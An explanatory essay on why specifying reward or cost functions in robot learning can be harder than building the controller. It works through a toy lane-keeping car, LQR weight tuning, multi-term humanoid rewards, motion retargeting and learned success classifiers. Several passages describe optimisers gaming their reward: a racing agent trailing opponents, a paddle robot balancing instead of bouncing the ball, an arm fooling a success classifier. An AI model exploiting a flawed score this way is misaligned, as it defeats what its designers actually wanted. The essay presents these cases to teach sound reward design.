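# Specifying the reward or cost function in robot learning, and why it can be harder than building the controller

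## The robot's controller, its score, and which is harder to obtain

A robot's controller is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Engineers can write that rule by hand, but for many tasks they let a computer search for it by trying out behaviour, in a simulator or on the robot itself, and keeping whatever works best. To compare attempts, the computer needs a numerical score for each one. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with trial and error, this score is called a reward. Control engineers usually work with a cost instead. Somebody has to supply the score in either case, and some roboticists have come to think that this is harder than building the controller.

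The claim is easiest to see with a robot that a person can already drive by remote control, such as a small car with a camera that an operator steers down a road and around obstacles. The hardware is evidently good enough; as a writer for the engineering site Wevolver notes, teleoperation proves that the robot can physically perform the task. The remaining problem is to replace the operator. *3d The bottleneck in robot programming* (2022), a short blog post, argues that the missing part is a numerical judgement of the car's actions. The operator makes this judgement continually but never writes it down. Until a program can make it too, an optimiser cannot use recordings of the drives, even a thousand of them. A program could learn to copy the operator's steering without a score, but copying has its own problems.

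### A car, a lane and an obstacle

*Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), defines the basic terms, which a toy version of the car can illustrate. The car is 2 metres wide and starts in the centre of a lane 4 metres wide. An obstacle 1 metre wide stands in the middle of the lane, 30 metres ahead of the car. A run lasts five steps. At each step the car either stands still or drives 10 metres forward, and if it drives it can go straight or shift 1 metre to the left or right.

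The state is the information about the situation that affects what happens next, here the car's distance along the road and its offset from the lane centre. The action is one of the four moves. A controller, which researchers usually call a policy, maps states to actions. "Drive straight until the obstacle is 20 metres away, shift left until level with it, then shift back to the centre" is a complete controller for this road. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

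A cost function assigns a number to each step, and the aim is to keep the total small. The blog post suggests a large penalty for collisions and a small one for lane-keeping errors. Here the car gets a penalty of 1 for every metre it is off the lane centre at the end of a step, and 100 for hitting the obstacle, which also ends the run. A car that drives straight ahead hits the obstacle on the third step, for a total of 100. To clear it, the car's centre must be at least 1.5 metres to one side (half the car's width plus half the obstacle's), which in whole metres means 2. The controller just described produces offsets of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 metres, for a total of 4. It puts the car briefly over the lane line, as a human driver would on an empty road.

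A reward function is a cost function with the sign changed. If a step has cost c, its reward is −c, so the crash has a reward of −100 and the detour −4, and the controller that minimizes total cost also maximizes total reward. Which term people use depends mostly on the field they trained in. Optimal control assumes a known model of how each state follows from the last, while reinforcement learning works from measured data, but Kober and colleagues treat the objective as common to both.

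The sum of the rewards over a run is the return. Often later rewards count for less:

J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀ is the reward at the first step, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E stands for the average over runs, because wheels slip and the same controller will not always produce the same trajectory. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for the detour is 0.9 + 1.62 + 0.729, or about 3.25, and the penalty for the crash is 81. Discounting does not change the order in this case, but it can in others. Kober and colleagues also warn that a low γ makes controllers short-sighted and can make a robot's control law unstable. Choosing γ is therefore already part of judging which behaviour is better. An optimiser is any planning or learning method that searches for a controller with a good return.

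### Finding good behaviour and saying what good behaviour is

On this road the optimiser's job is trivial. Four moves and five steps give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, and a laptop can quickly evaluate them all. Sixteen have zero cost, and in all of them the car stays in the middle of the lane but stops short of the obstacle, never getting past 20 metres. The lowest-cost sequence that gets past the obstacle has a cost of 4, so a perfect optimiser rejects it. Because the search covers every sequence, the fault is in the cost function, which has no penalty for standing still because its author left out the requirement that the car make progress along the road.

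Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, distinguishes two problems. "The RL Problem" is how to optimise a given reward efficiently. "The Reward Problem" is where the reward comes from, who designs it and how a person's loose idea of good behaviour becomes a signal that a program can maximise. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the field has put a great deal of effort into the first and not nearly enough into the second. Some colleagues reply that research on algorithms can proceed with any reward. Mathewson answers that an algorithm tested only on rewards its own designers wrote has not been shown to work on other rewards. Others compare asking where rewards come from to asking where the labels in supervised learning come from. Mathewson accepts the comparison, but adds that people who build labelled datasets document and question their labels more than reinforcement learning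 researchers do their rewards.

This is a good argument that the reward deserves more attention, but a weaker one that the reward is harder to obtain than the controller. One of Mathewson's own examples suggests the opposite. The DeepMind team that mastered the board game Go described its reward in two brief sentences: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every other step. The team did have to adopt a rule set that a computer could apply, because human players do not always agree on when a game is over and who has won. But the achievement was the deep networks and tree search that turned this reward into skilled play. Mathewson would reply that games, unlike the world, are designed to have scores.

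### Why the score might be the harder half

The case for the bottleneck claim rests on four premises, and they are not equally strong.

People can do a task well without being able to state what they want from it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that they drive competently but do not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". They remark in a footnote that a driver perhaps maximises personal happiness, but a program needs more than this English description; it needs happiness as a function of the car's state. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, likewise attribute part of the difficulty to the user's merely implicit understanding of the task. This all seems right, but drivers cannot state their steering rule either, so unspoken knowledge makes both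 the reward and the controller hard to specify. An operator who cannot define a good drive can still watch one and press a button to judge it, and *TOPReward* (2026) lists two recent systems, RL-100 and π*0.6, that improve real robots using this kind of human verdict. This approach requires a person's attention for every run.

The score also requires measurements that the controller may not need. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau drove a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University with a small neural network that mapped coarse camera images directly to steering angles. Such a network doesn't have to compute the distance to the lane centre or detect a collision. The toy cost function needs both at every step, and on a real road someone has to build a perception system to provide them. Bagnell (2015) recalls in *An Invitation to Imitation* that on the off-road robot Crusher, the code that turned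 perception into cost took more engineering effort than any other piece.

In a simulator, though, these measurements are already available, because a program that simulates a bottle stores its height as a number. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) describes robot-hand tasks whose task-specific reward is mostly the success test, for example that the bottle is at least 0.25 metres up or that the lightbulb has turned through more than a full circle. Engineers can also fit a training rig with sensors that the finished robot won't carry. The measurement premise therefore applies most strongly to robots that must learn in places without added sensors, such as an ordinary kitchen.

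A reward function also has to give an exact weight to each thing the designer cares about. For highway driving, Abbeel and Ng list following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, gives the example of deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. In the toy example the rate is 100 to 1, which makes hitting the obstacle exactly as bad as spending 100 steps a metre off centre. That penalty is too high if the obstacle is a cardboard box and far too low if it is a child. Someone writing a controller by hand makes the same trade-offs case by case, by deciding when to swerve, but never has to state a general rate, so in this respect the score is harder to specify.

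In Mathewson's account of Sony AI's racing program for the video game Gran Turismo, the reward at first left out overtaking. The team rewarded progress around the track and penalised crashes and leaving the course. When the opponent was fast enough, the program learned to follow it and collect progress reward without risking a collision. The team then added a reward for overtaking.

The argument depends most on the remaining premise, about coverage: a score has to be right for every behaviour the optimiser can reach, while a controller has to be right only in the situations it meets. Optimisation also favours behaviours that the score wrongly rates as good. Operators don't park in front of an obstacle for good, so someone could check the toy cost function against every recorded drive and never notice that it assigns parking zero cost. Kober and colleagues give a physical example, in which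 a robot arm should bounce a ball on a paddle. If the reward includes the distance between the ball and the highest point it ought to reach, many of the solutions an optimiser settles on will lift the paddle with the ball resting on it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general problem. It separates the specified goal from the algorithm that optimises it, and analyses what the user loses when the goal leaves something out.

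Controllers that copy human behaviour can also drift into situations they were not trained on. Bagnell considers a program that has learned to steer from recorded driving and errs with a small probability ε at each step. An early mistake puts the car near the edge of the road, where the recordings contain almost nothing, and this makes the next mistake more likely. Over T steps, the best general guarantee is therefore on the order of T²ε mistakes, rather than the Tε one would hope for. With 100 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, the program could make mistakes at all 100 steps instead of about one. The remedy is to let the learned controller drive, have the human supply the correct steering for the situations it gets into, and retrain. In a driving video game, this reduced failures from three or four a lap to nearly none.

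A teacher can correct a controller in the states it reaches. An engineer can also repair a score by watching for loopholes the optimiser finds and closing them, as the Gran Turismo team did. Repairing the score is harder, though only in degree, because it has to work for controllers nobody has seen yet, including all the bad ones the optimiser tries along the way. Each repair also leads the optimiser to controllers it had not tried before.

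### What the specialists actually claim

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to infer a reward from behaviour. They wanted to recover the reward function because, in words quoted by The Gradient, it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The toy road shows what they mean by transferable. If we record the operator's moves as a list (straight, left, left, right, right), move the obstacle from 30 metres to 20, and replay the list, the car is only 1 metre off centre when it reaches the obstacle, and hits it. The cost function still applies unchanged. A list of moves is a poor controller, though, and the rule that starts shifting 20 metres before the obstacle also still works. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the milder claim that a learned reward remains a useful basis when the new robot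 or its surroundings differ a little from the old.

A succinct reward function can still be hard to find, just as a safe's combination is short but hard to guess. Ng and Russell themselves call it a key issue that a large set of reward functions will fit the same observed behaviour, so even a perfect demonstration does not single out the right one.

Kober, Bagnell and Peters offer evidence for both sides. They list four "curses" of reinforcement learning on robots, one of which is goal specification, because defining a good reward is surprisingly difficult in practice. The other three make it hard to find the behaviour. One is the number of possible states. Bouncing a ball on a paddle with a seven-jointed arm involves 20 state dimensions, and dividing each into only ten levels gives 10²⁰ states. Another is that real trials are slow and wear out the hardware, and the third is that simulators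 diverge from the robot they model. In their passage on goal specification, they also concede that writing a reward is "often dramatically simpler than specifying the behavior itself". Abbeel and Ng concede nearly the same point, although they call reward specification a significant barrier to the use of reinforcement learning.

These claims are compatible because they make different comparisons. Writing a reward is usually easier than writing the behaviour by hand. The bottleneck claim compares writing a reward with letting an optimiser find the behaviour once the reward exists. Which of those is harder depends on how good optimisers are, and they have improved a great deal since 2013. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that algorithms can now train robots efficiently in the real world but are held back by a lack of accurate rewards, which still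 come from people labelling runs or from brittle hand-tuned formulas. After testing 22 vision-language models as judges of robot runs, they call reward modelling "a key bottleneck for real-world RL". This claim covers only reinforcement learning on real robots and allows for other bottlenecks.

Agrawal (2022) goes further in *The Task Specification Problem*, arguing that the main obstacle to a general-purpose robot is how people transfer their knowledge to robots, rather than the learning algorithms or the hardware. That transfer includes demonstrations and instructions as well as scores, so someone could agree with Agrawal and still think reward functions are a side issue. Others would blame the whole training setup, including resets and simulators. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* also provides a counterexample, in its robot-hand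 tasks, to the claim that the score is always harder to obtain than the controller. It used no dense shaping or tuning for individual tasks, only light penalties on joint speed and abrupt actions, which were shared by every task. However, putting a plate in a dishrack did require an extra reward for returning the arm home afterwards.

### What evidence would settle it

The most useful experiments vary either the score or the controller's training and keep the other fixed. *Event2Reward* (2026) reports such an experiment on six real-robot tasks. Within each task, the learning settings were the same and only the reward model, a trained program that outputs the score, differed. After 30 minutes of training, average success on precise insertion tasks was 60.0 per cent with the new reward model and 37.8 per cent with Robometer, the strongest learned alternative. On three manipulation tasks, which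 started from a large pretrained controller, the figures were 90.0 and 81.7 per cent. The better score improved behaviour in both groups, with a larger gain on the insertion tasks, where the robot did not start from such a controller.

This does not show how much a better optimiser would have helped with the same score. Under the better reward model, 40 per cent of insertion attempts still failed, which could be due to the model's remaining errors or the short training time. A run with a careful human judging every attempt would help to separate the two, because human judgement is about as good a score as is available for this kind of task. If learning succeeds with the human judge but fails with the automatic one, the score was the obstacle. If it fails with both, the more likely cause is the optimiser, or feedback that is too infrequent to learn from.

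Success rates also don't measure labour, and the bottleneck depends partly on where the working hours go. Bagnell's recollection of Crusher is evidence about labour, but it concerns one vehicle, and he helped develop the methods that automate the chore he describes. A fair comparison would log the hours that teams spend on scores and on everything else, across tasks as different as lifting a bottle and driving in traffic, because the answer could easily differ between them.

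## Building a cost function from features and weights

Most hand-written scores have the same shape. An engineer chooses some measurable quantities, called features, multiplies each one by a weight that says how much a unit of it counts, and adds up the results:

cost = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

A quantity the engineer wants more of, such as distance covered, has a minus sign in the cost function. Papers on reinforcement learning usually write the same sum as a reward, with the signs reversed. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) describe this weighted sum as the usual form in practical applications. They add that both the weights and the functions inside the sum need tuning, and that no systematic procedure exists for doing so. Engineers do, however, customarily start by listing the outcomes that matter, then find a feature for each, choose its form in the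 sum, settle its scale, and finally set the weights.

### From outcomes to features

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the reward terms of published driving systems into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. A car's sensors cannot measure any of these directly, so the engineer has to find a measurable stand-in for each, and most stand-ins fail in some situations.

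Progress is harder to specify than it looks. A bonus for reaching the destination matches the aim but is given only at the end, so many designs reward speed or distance travelled at each step. A car can earn that reward while driving the wrong way. Measuring the straight-line distance to the destination fixes this but fails where the road bends away from the destination. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer to measure the distance covered along the planned route.

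Reward functions that account for comfort penalise hard acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or large steering angles. A penalty on hard braking makes the ride smoother, but it also penalises emergency stops. In nine of the papers in the review, the reward did not include comfort.

The simplest safety feature is 1 if the car has hit something and 0 otherwise, so it has the same value for a scrape at walking pace as for a crash at speed. One published formula multiplies the penalty by the squared speed plus 0.5. With speed in metres per second, the penalty is 4.5 times the base for a collision at 2 and 100.5 times the base for one at 10. To penalise near misses as well, other designs estimate the time to collision, meaning the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or course, and apply a penalty when it drops below a threshold. With a threshold of 3 seconds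 and a penalty of one divided by the time, a car doing 10 metres per second gets no penalty at 40 metres from an obstacle, 0.5 at 20 metres and 1 at 10 metres. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend using both a collision term and a risk term.

### Form and scale

The same measurement can enter the sum in several forms. The table gives the cost of being a distance d from the lane centre for four common forms. The threshold is 1 metre, the distance at which the car touches the line.

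| Offset d | Linear | Squared | Threshold | Exponential, 1 − exp(−d²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1 m | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 2 m | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 m | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |

A linear cost increases by the same amount for every extra metre of error, so one step at 2 metres adds as much as two steps at 1 metre. Squaring the error gives large errors disproportionately more weight, which favours a long, small deviation over a short, large one. A threshold suits a rule such as staying inside the line, but its value is constant on each side, so it gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. The exponential form behaves like the squared one near the target and then flattens out, so no single bad step can dominate the total.

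Robot papers usually write the exponential form as a reward, exp(−error²/σ²), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), where a humanoid learns to copy reference motions, σ is 0.3 metres for the positions of its body parts. The reward is 0.89 if every part is 0.1 metres out, 0.37 at 0.3 metres and 0.02 at 0.6 metres. At 1 metre it is about 0.00001, and moving 10 centimetres closer raises it only to about 0.0001, so the robot gets almost no guidance back to the reference motion. A larger σ would help in that case but would make the reward less sensitive to small errors.

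Scale matters in the other forms too, because a weight sets how much each unit of its feature adds to the cost. If the engineer switches a linear offset cost from metres to centimetres, every reading becomes 100 times larger, and the weight must be divided by 100 to keep the cost the same. The engineer therefore can't tell how important a feature is from its weight alone.

### Three drives and their costs

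The earlier cost function for the car gave no credit for moving forward, which made parking free. The obvious repair is to add progress:

total cost = w_d × deviation + w_c × collision − w_p × progress

The next example uses a longer stretch of the same road, 100 metres in ten steps. The obstacle now runs from 60 to 70 metres, and the car must be 2 metres off centre at both points to get past it. Deviation is the sum of the offsets at the ends of the steps, collision is 1 or 0, and progress is the distance covered in metres. A drive that swerves round the obstacle has offsets of 1, 2, 2 and 1 metres at 50, 60, 70 and 80 metres, so its deviation is 6. For comparison, a second drive goes straight into the obstacle, and in a third the car stays parked. Both cost columns use w_p = 1 and w_c = 50.

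| Drive | Progress | Deviation | Collision | Cost, w_d = 10 | Cost, w_d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 100 | 6 | 0 | −40 | +20 |
| Crash | 60 | 0 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With w_d = 10, the swerve has the lowest cost. An engineer who finds the car's lane-keeping sloppy might reasonably double w_d and leave the collision weight unchanged. The swerve then costs 120 − 100 = +20, and the crash, in which the car never leaves the lane centre, has the lowest cost of the three.

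The swerve ranks above the crash as long as 6w_d is less than 40w_p + w_c. The left side is the penalty for the detour, and the right side is the penalty for the collision and the 40 metres of road lost. With these values the ranking flips at w_d = 15, and if w_c were 100 it would flip at about 23. Whether a weight is too high or too low therefore depends on the others. Multiplying all of them by ten doesn't change the ranking, because only their ratios matter.

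Changing the form of a feature can also give the crash a lower cost than the swerve. If the engineer squares the offsets, the swerve's deviation becomes 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. With the original weight of 10, the swerve's total cost is then 0 and the crash's is −10.

In both columns, the crash also has a lower cost than staying parked, which should worry the engineer. The car can still stop short of the obstacle, as it did under the earlier cost function. Driving straight for 50 metres and then stopping has a cost of −50, which is lower than the cost of any of the three drives even at w_d = 10. The swerve has a lower cost than stopping only if w_d is below about 8.3.

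Most of the driving papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed add up their terms without explicit weights. The difficulty of choosing weights remains, because the scale of each term acts as a weight. If a collision penalty is 50 and progress is measured in metres, one collision cancels out 50 metres of progress. Other papers set weights by hand, and Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for doing so.

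### When the controller follows from the cost

In one classical case the mathematics takes care of the optimiser's job completely, and the engineer only has to choose the weights. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, applies when the rate of change of the state is linear, ẋ = Ax + Bu, and the cost is quadratic:

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Here x lists the errors, such as the car's offset from the lane centre, and u lists the commands, such as the steering angle. The matrices A and B describe how the car responds, while Q and R hold the weights. If Q and R are diagonal, J is simply a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands, added up over time. The commands have to cost something, or the best controller would correct every error with unlimited force. The engineer solves the algebraic Riccati equation

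AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0

for the matrix P, and the best controller is then u = −Kx, with K = R⁻¹BᵀP. It takes no trial runs and no search.

Many engineers choose initial weights using Bryson's rule, which gives each squared term a weight of 1/(largest acceptable value)². If the car may stray at most 0.5 metres, the weight on offset is 1/0.5² = 4. If it may steer by at most 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the weight on steering is 1/0.2² = 25. Each term then equals 1 when its quantity reaches its limit, which puts metres and radians on a common scale.

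A simplified car can illustrate the calculation. It moves at 10 metres per second, and steering by u radians makes it drift sideways at 10u metres per second. (A real car has to turn first.) The offset is the only state, so A = 0, B = 10, Q = 4 and R = 25. The Riccati equation reduces to 4 − 4P² = 0, so P = 1 and K = 10/25 = 0.4. The controller steers back by 0.4 radians for every metre of offset. At half a metre it steers by 0.2 radians, so offset and steering reach their limits together. If the engineer accepts a full metre of offset, Q falls to 1 and K to 0.2, and the controller steers more gently.

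The rule does not enforce those limits. If a gust pushes the first car 1 metre off centre, the controller steers by 0.4 radians, twice the acceptable amount. Engineers therefore simulate the controller, compare its behaviour with the specification, and adjust Q and R. They can also revise the features. In a textbook chapter on LQR, Hespanha notes that the available sensors typically determine what a controller can measure, but that the designer chooses which outputs to keep small and should treat them as design parameters.

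LQR is one of the clearest cases in which specifying the cost function is the bottleneck, because computing the controller takes almost no work once the weights and a model of the car exist. Tuning the weights complicates this claim, because an engineer who raises Q when the car responds sluggishly is adjusting the controller without having learned anything new about what the passengers want. LQR also covers only a small part of driving. Its quadratic cost has a single lowest point, so it can pull the car towards the lane centre, but it cannot assign a low cost to both sides of an obstacle and a high cost to the middle.

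### A reward table with 27 terms

No such equation is available for a humanoid getting up off the floor, and the reward has more terms. In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025), a Unitree G1 learns to stand up from flat ground and from leaning on a platform, a wall or a slope. The robot is 1.32 metres tall and has 23 powered joints. Its reward function has 27 terms in four groups.

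Only two of the 27 terms, the task terms, concern getting up itself. They reward a head height of at least 1 metre and an upright base. Ten style terms affect how the robot gets up. Some penalise twisting the waist too far or putting the feet too far apart, and others reward level ankles and vertical shins. Nine regularisation terms protect the hardware and smooth the motion by penalising torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of command and joints beyond their limits. The last six terms apply only after the robot has risen past a certain height, and reward it for standing still in a good posture.

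The weights run from −100, for joints beyond their position limits, to 20, for level ankles. The weight smallest in magnitude is −0.00000025, for joint acceleration, which is 400 million times smaller than the position-limit weight. Much of this gap comes from the units. If all 23 joints accelerate at 100 radians per second squared, the squared accelerations add up to 230,000, and the term contributes about −0.06. A joint 0.01 radians past its upper limit contributes −1.

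Some weights and terms also change with the terrain or the robot's starting position, even though a person would call it all the same task. The penalty for a knee outside its permitted range is 0.25 on flat ground and 10 on the other terrains, and the penalty for stumbling against something is 0 on flat ground and 25 elsewhere. To train the robot to get up from lying on its front, the team tightened the hip penalties, changed the weights of the groups and replaced the shin term with one for the thighs.

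The method trains a separate critic, a network that predicts the reward still to come, for each of the four groups of reward terms. It normalises the critics' signals before combining them, with weights of 2.5 for the task, 1 for style, 0.1 for regularisation and 1 for behaviour after the task. With the same reward terms but a single critic, the simulated robot never stood up on any of the terrains. Even the full reward did not make the motion smooth enough, so the team had to add a smoothness condition to the learning algorithm itself. On the real robot, the version with this condition succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials, compared with 11 out of 20 without it.

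Long tables like this are common. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 16 terms for walking, with weights from −10 to 2. *HORIZON* (2026), a paper on legged locomotion, uses a weight of −0.00000025 for joint acceleration, the same as for the standing-up robot, although it normalises the acceleration first. The standing-up team adapted several regularisation terms from earlier work, and the matching weight suggests that researchers reuse weights as well.

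In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but they train robots to walk with fewer than ten kinds. The robot earns reward for following the commanded speed and direction, for lifting its feet to a target height, and for each time step it has not fallen. It loses reward for extreme poses, crossed or splayed feet, a tilted torso and abrupt joint commands. The penalties start small and grow as the robot stays up longer. Training takes 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the same terms work on two humanoids and with three learning algorithms.

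Weights tuned for one learning algorithm may not carry over to another. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) started with a reward function that produced a natural walk with PPO, the usual learning algorithm for simulated robots. With their own algorithm, the same function produced a gait with such abrupt arm movements that they considered it unfit for a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed this, but robots trained using PPO with those penalties walked too slowly. In practice, the weights also compensate for the behaviour of a particular optimiser, much as the LQR engineer's Q and R do. If they only described good walking, the choice of algorithm should matter much less. This counts against Ng and Russell's claim that a reward function is the most transferable definition of a task. The claim may hold for some ideal reward function, but a hand-tuned one depends partly on the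 algorithm it was tuned for.

Ishihara and colleagues try to spare the engineer from setting weights. Their robot, which has six telescopic legs with wheels, also has to stand up. The engineer writes down conditions: each joint must end within 0.001 radians or metres of its target, the robot must never fall or touch the floor with its body, and no hip may swing faster than 2 radians per second. Each condition has a weight, which the algorithm raises while the robot violates the condition and lowers when the robot satisfies it by a comfortable margin. In simulation, the robot reached its target pose with this method but not with any of five hand-designed reward functions. Those five were weak baselines, since each had only a pose term and a penalty for falling, and the team does not claim that no reward function could succeed. But an engineer can justify a limit in radians more easily than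 a weight, which is also the appeal of Bryson's rule.

### Replacing reward terms with recorded motion

Much of a long reward table describes how a body ought to move, and a recording of a person moving contains that already. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, train humanoids to track such recordings with this reward:

r = Σ exp(−ē/σ²) − λ_l × (joint limits) − λ_s × (abrupt commands) − λ_c × (self-collisions)

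The sum has four equally weighted terms, for position, rotation, linear velocity and angular velocity. In each term, ē is the mean squared difference between selected parts of the robot's body and their targets in the recording. The weights of the penalties are λ_l, λ_s and λ_c. A real humanoid learned to sprint, turn cartwheels and do jumping spins with the same terms and settings. The reward has no term for foot height or knee angle because the person in the recording already lifts their feet and bends their knees.

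The remaining weights still matter. The reward in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* follows the same pattern with eight terms. Perfect tracking adds at most 4.5 and staying upright adds another 1, but a single joint outside its limits subtracts 10, which is enough to cancel out an otherwise perfect step.

In *OmniRetarget*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to carrying boxes, climbing onto platforms and crawling over slopes. They count five reward terms, which slightly understates the total because the body-tracking term combines the four parts above. They took the weights from BeyondMimic and did not tune them.

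Imitating recorded human motion can shift work from choosing reward terms to preparing the data. A robot has different proportions from a person, so engineers have to convert the recorded motion to fit the robot's body, a step called retargeting. If this is done badly, the feet in the converted motion slide along the floor or sink into it, and the robot earns reward for imitating something physically impossible. Earlier teams often dealt with this by adding reward terms for foot contact, slipping and time in the air.

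Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, measured how bad motion data affects training when the reward isn't adjusted to compensate. They kept BeyondMimic's training method fixed and fed it 21 motions, each converted for the robot in four ways. For 14 motions, success rates were above 98 per cent with every conversion. For the other seven, the choice of conversion could make a large difference. In simulation, a two-minute dance succeeded in 0 of 100 trials with one conversion and in 99 or 100 with the other three. The failed conversion had the robot's body sinking into the ground. In a running motion with stops and starts, another conversion passed the robot's legs through each other, and the success rate was 20 per cent, against 98 and 100 for the two best. The starting frame also mattered, and the success rate for one version of a turning motion rose from 47 to 100 per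 cent when the robot began 49 frames later.

The differences are larger when robots handle objects. Yang and colleagues trained robots with identical settings on box-carrying motions from four retargeting methods. Average success was 82.2 per cent with their own method and 71.3, 50.8 and 3.9 per cent with the others. The method with the lowest figure was designed for static surroundings, so the result is weak evidence of how well it does its intended job. The reward was the same in all four cases, so no one could have predicted the results from the reward function alone.

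Retargeting still needs a cost function, because it is itself an optimisation. Yang and colleagues connect points on the body, the object and the ground into a mesh, then find the robot pose that distorts this mesh least while changing smoothly from frame to frame. They also impose strict conditions that keep the feet from sliding and the limbs from passing through things. Araújo and colleagues' own method minimises a weighted sum of position and rotation errors. It produced sudden jumps in the robot's waist during one dance, and they suggest that some motions may need further tuning of the weights. The weights are easier to set at this stage because an engineer can look at the converted motion before training starts.

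Sometimes the engineer has to change the reward. When Yang and colleagues taught a robot to do a backflip off a wall, the recorded person's foot flexed against the surface, but the robot's rigid foot has to lie flatter to grip. It took an engineer's judgement to recognise that the robot shouldn't copy the person's foot. They deleted the term for foot orientation and doubled the permitted position error for the hands and feet, from 0.25 to 0.5 metres. The real robot then succeeded in all five attempts.

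Tracking also defines good behaviour as resemblance to one recording, so it has the same weakness as replaying a list of moves. If the obstacle were closer, a car following the recording would get a perfect score until it crashed. Yang and colleagues get around this by generating new reference motions for boxes of different sizes and positions, and the success rate across the enlarged set was 79.1 per cent, nearly as high as on the original motions. Liao and colleagues combine many tracked motions into one controller and use simple cost functions to steer it while the robot is running, for example to reach a point or avoid an obstacle. The recordings determine how the robot moves, but someone still has to write a cost for where to go and what to avoid.

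## Measuring success and giving partial credit

The cost functions for the lane car use its offset, its progress and whether it has hit something. A simulator already stores all three, but a real car has to measure them. Wheel sensors roughly measure progress and a bumper switch can detect a collision, but the offset has to come from a program that finds the lane in camera images.

For many tasks, especially those in which a robot arm handles objects, the engineer most wants to measure whether the robot succeeded. A reward given only on success or failure is called sparse, while a dense reward is given on most time steps and signals progress. A sparse reward usually specifies the task better, but a dense one is usually easier to learn from, and this tradeoff causes many of the problems described below.

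### Detecting success on a real robot

One option is to add sensors. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, list examples from earlier work: thermal cameras to follow liquids, motion-capture systems to track objects, and accelerometers to tell how a door is moving. These can work well, but each new task needs new equipment, and the robot can learn only where someone has installed it. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, a plain-language account of the same work, calls this "a significant bottleneck" to wider use of reinforcement learning in robotics.

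A person can judge almost any task by pressing a button, with no other equipment, but the effort depends on how often they have to press it. One judgment per run is manageable if the robot learns within a few hundred runs. But learning a task can involve tens or hundreds of thousands of camera images, which is too many for a person to judge individually. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, the robot collected about 25,000 images in four hours, and labeling them at one second each would take a person about seven hours.

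Singh and colleagues worked on a third option, a classifier that recognizes success from images. The user supplies photographs of the finished task, and the classifier learns to estimate the probability that a new image shows success. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 at a probability of 1, −0.7 at 0.5 and −4.6 at 0.01.

If the classifier stays fixed while the robot learns, the robot can learn to exploit its mistakes. Singh describes a robot arm that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The learning algorithm found an odd arm movement that led the classifier to give a success probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The failure examples in the training set had included no images of this kind. This is the coverage problem again, because a fixed classifier is safe only if its failure examples cover everything the robot could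 do, and no user can photograph all of that.

There are two ways to repair the classifier during training. An earlier method, VICE, treats images from the robot's own attempts as failures and keeps retraining the classifier on them. Once the robot finds a misleading pose, images of that pose are added to the failures and their score drops. But VICE needs many photographs of success, sometimes several thousand.

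Singh and colleagues added regular queries to the user. From the images collected since the last query, the program picks the one with the highest estimated probability of success, and the user says whether it really shows success. Picking the image the classifier is least sure about is more usual, but it did not work very well. Failures that the classifier mistakes for successes cause the most harm, and these are by definition among the images with high scores. A success with a wrongly low score does less harm, because the robot isn't drawn towards it.

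They tested the methods on a real arm, with 80 photographs of success for each task and ten trials of each trained controller.

| Task | Training time | Queries | Fixed classifier | VICE only | Queries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

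The person labelled fewer than one image in 200. I wouldn't read much into the middle columns, because in simulation the results of VICE and of queries alone varied a lot from one training run to the next. The contrast between the fixed classifier and the full method is much clearer because it is the same in all three tasks.

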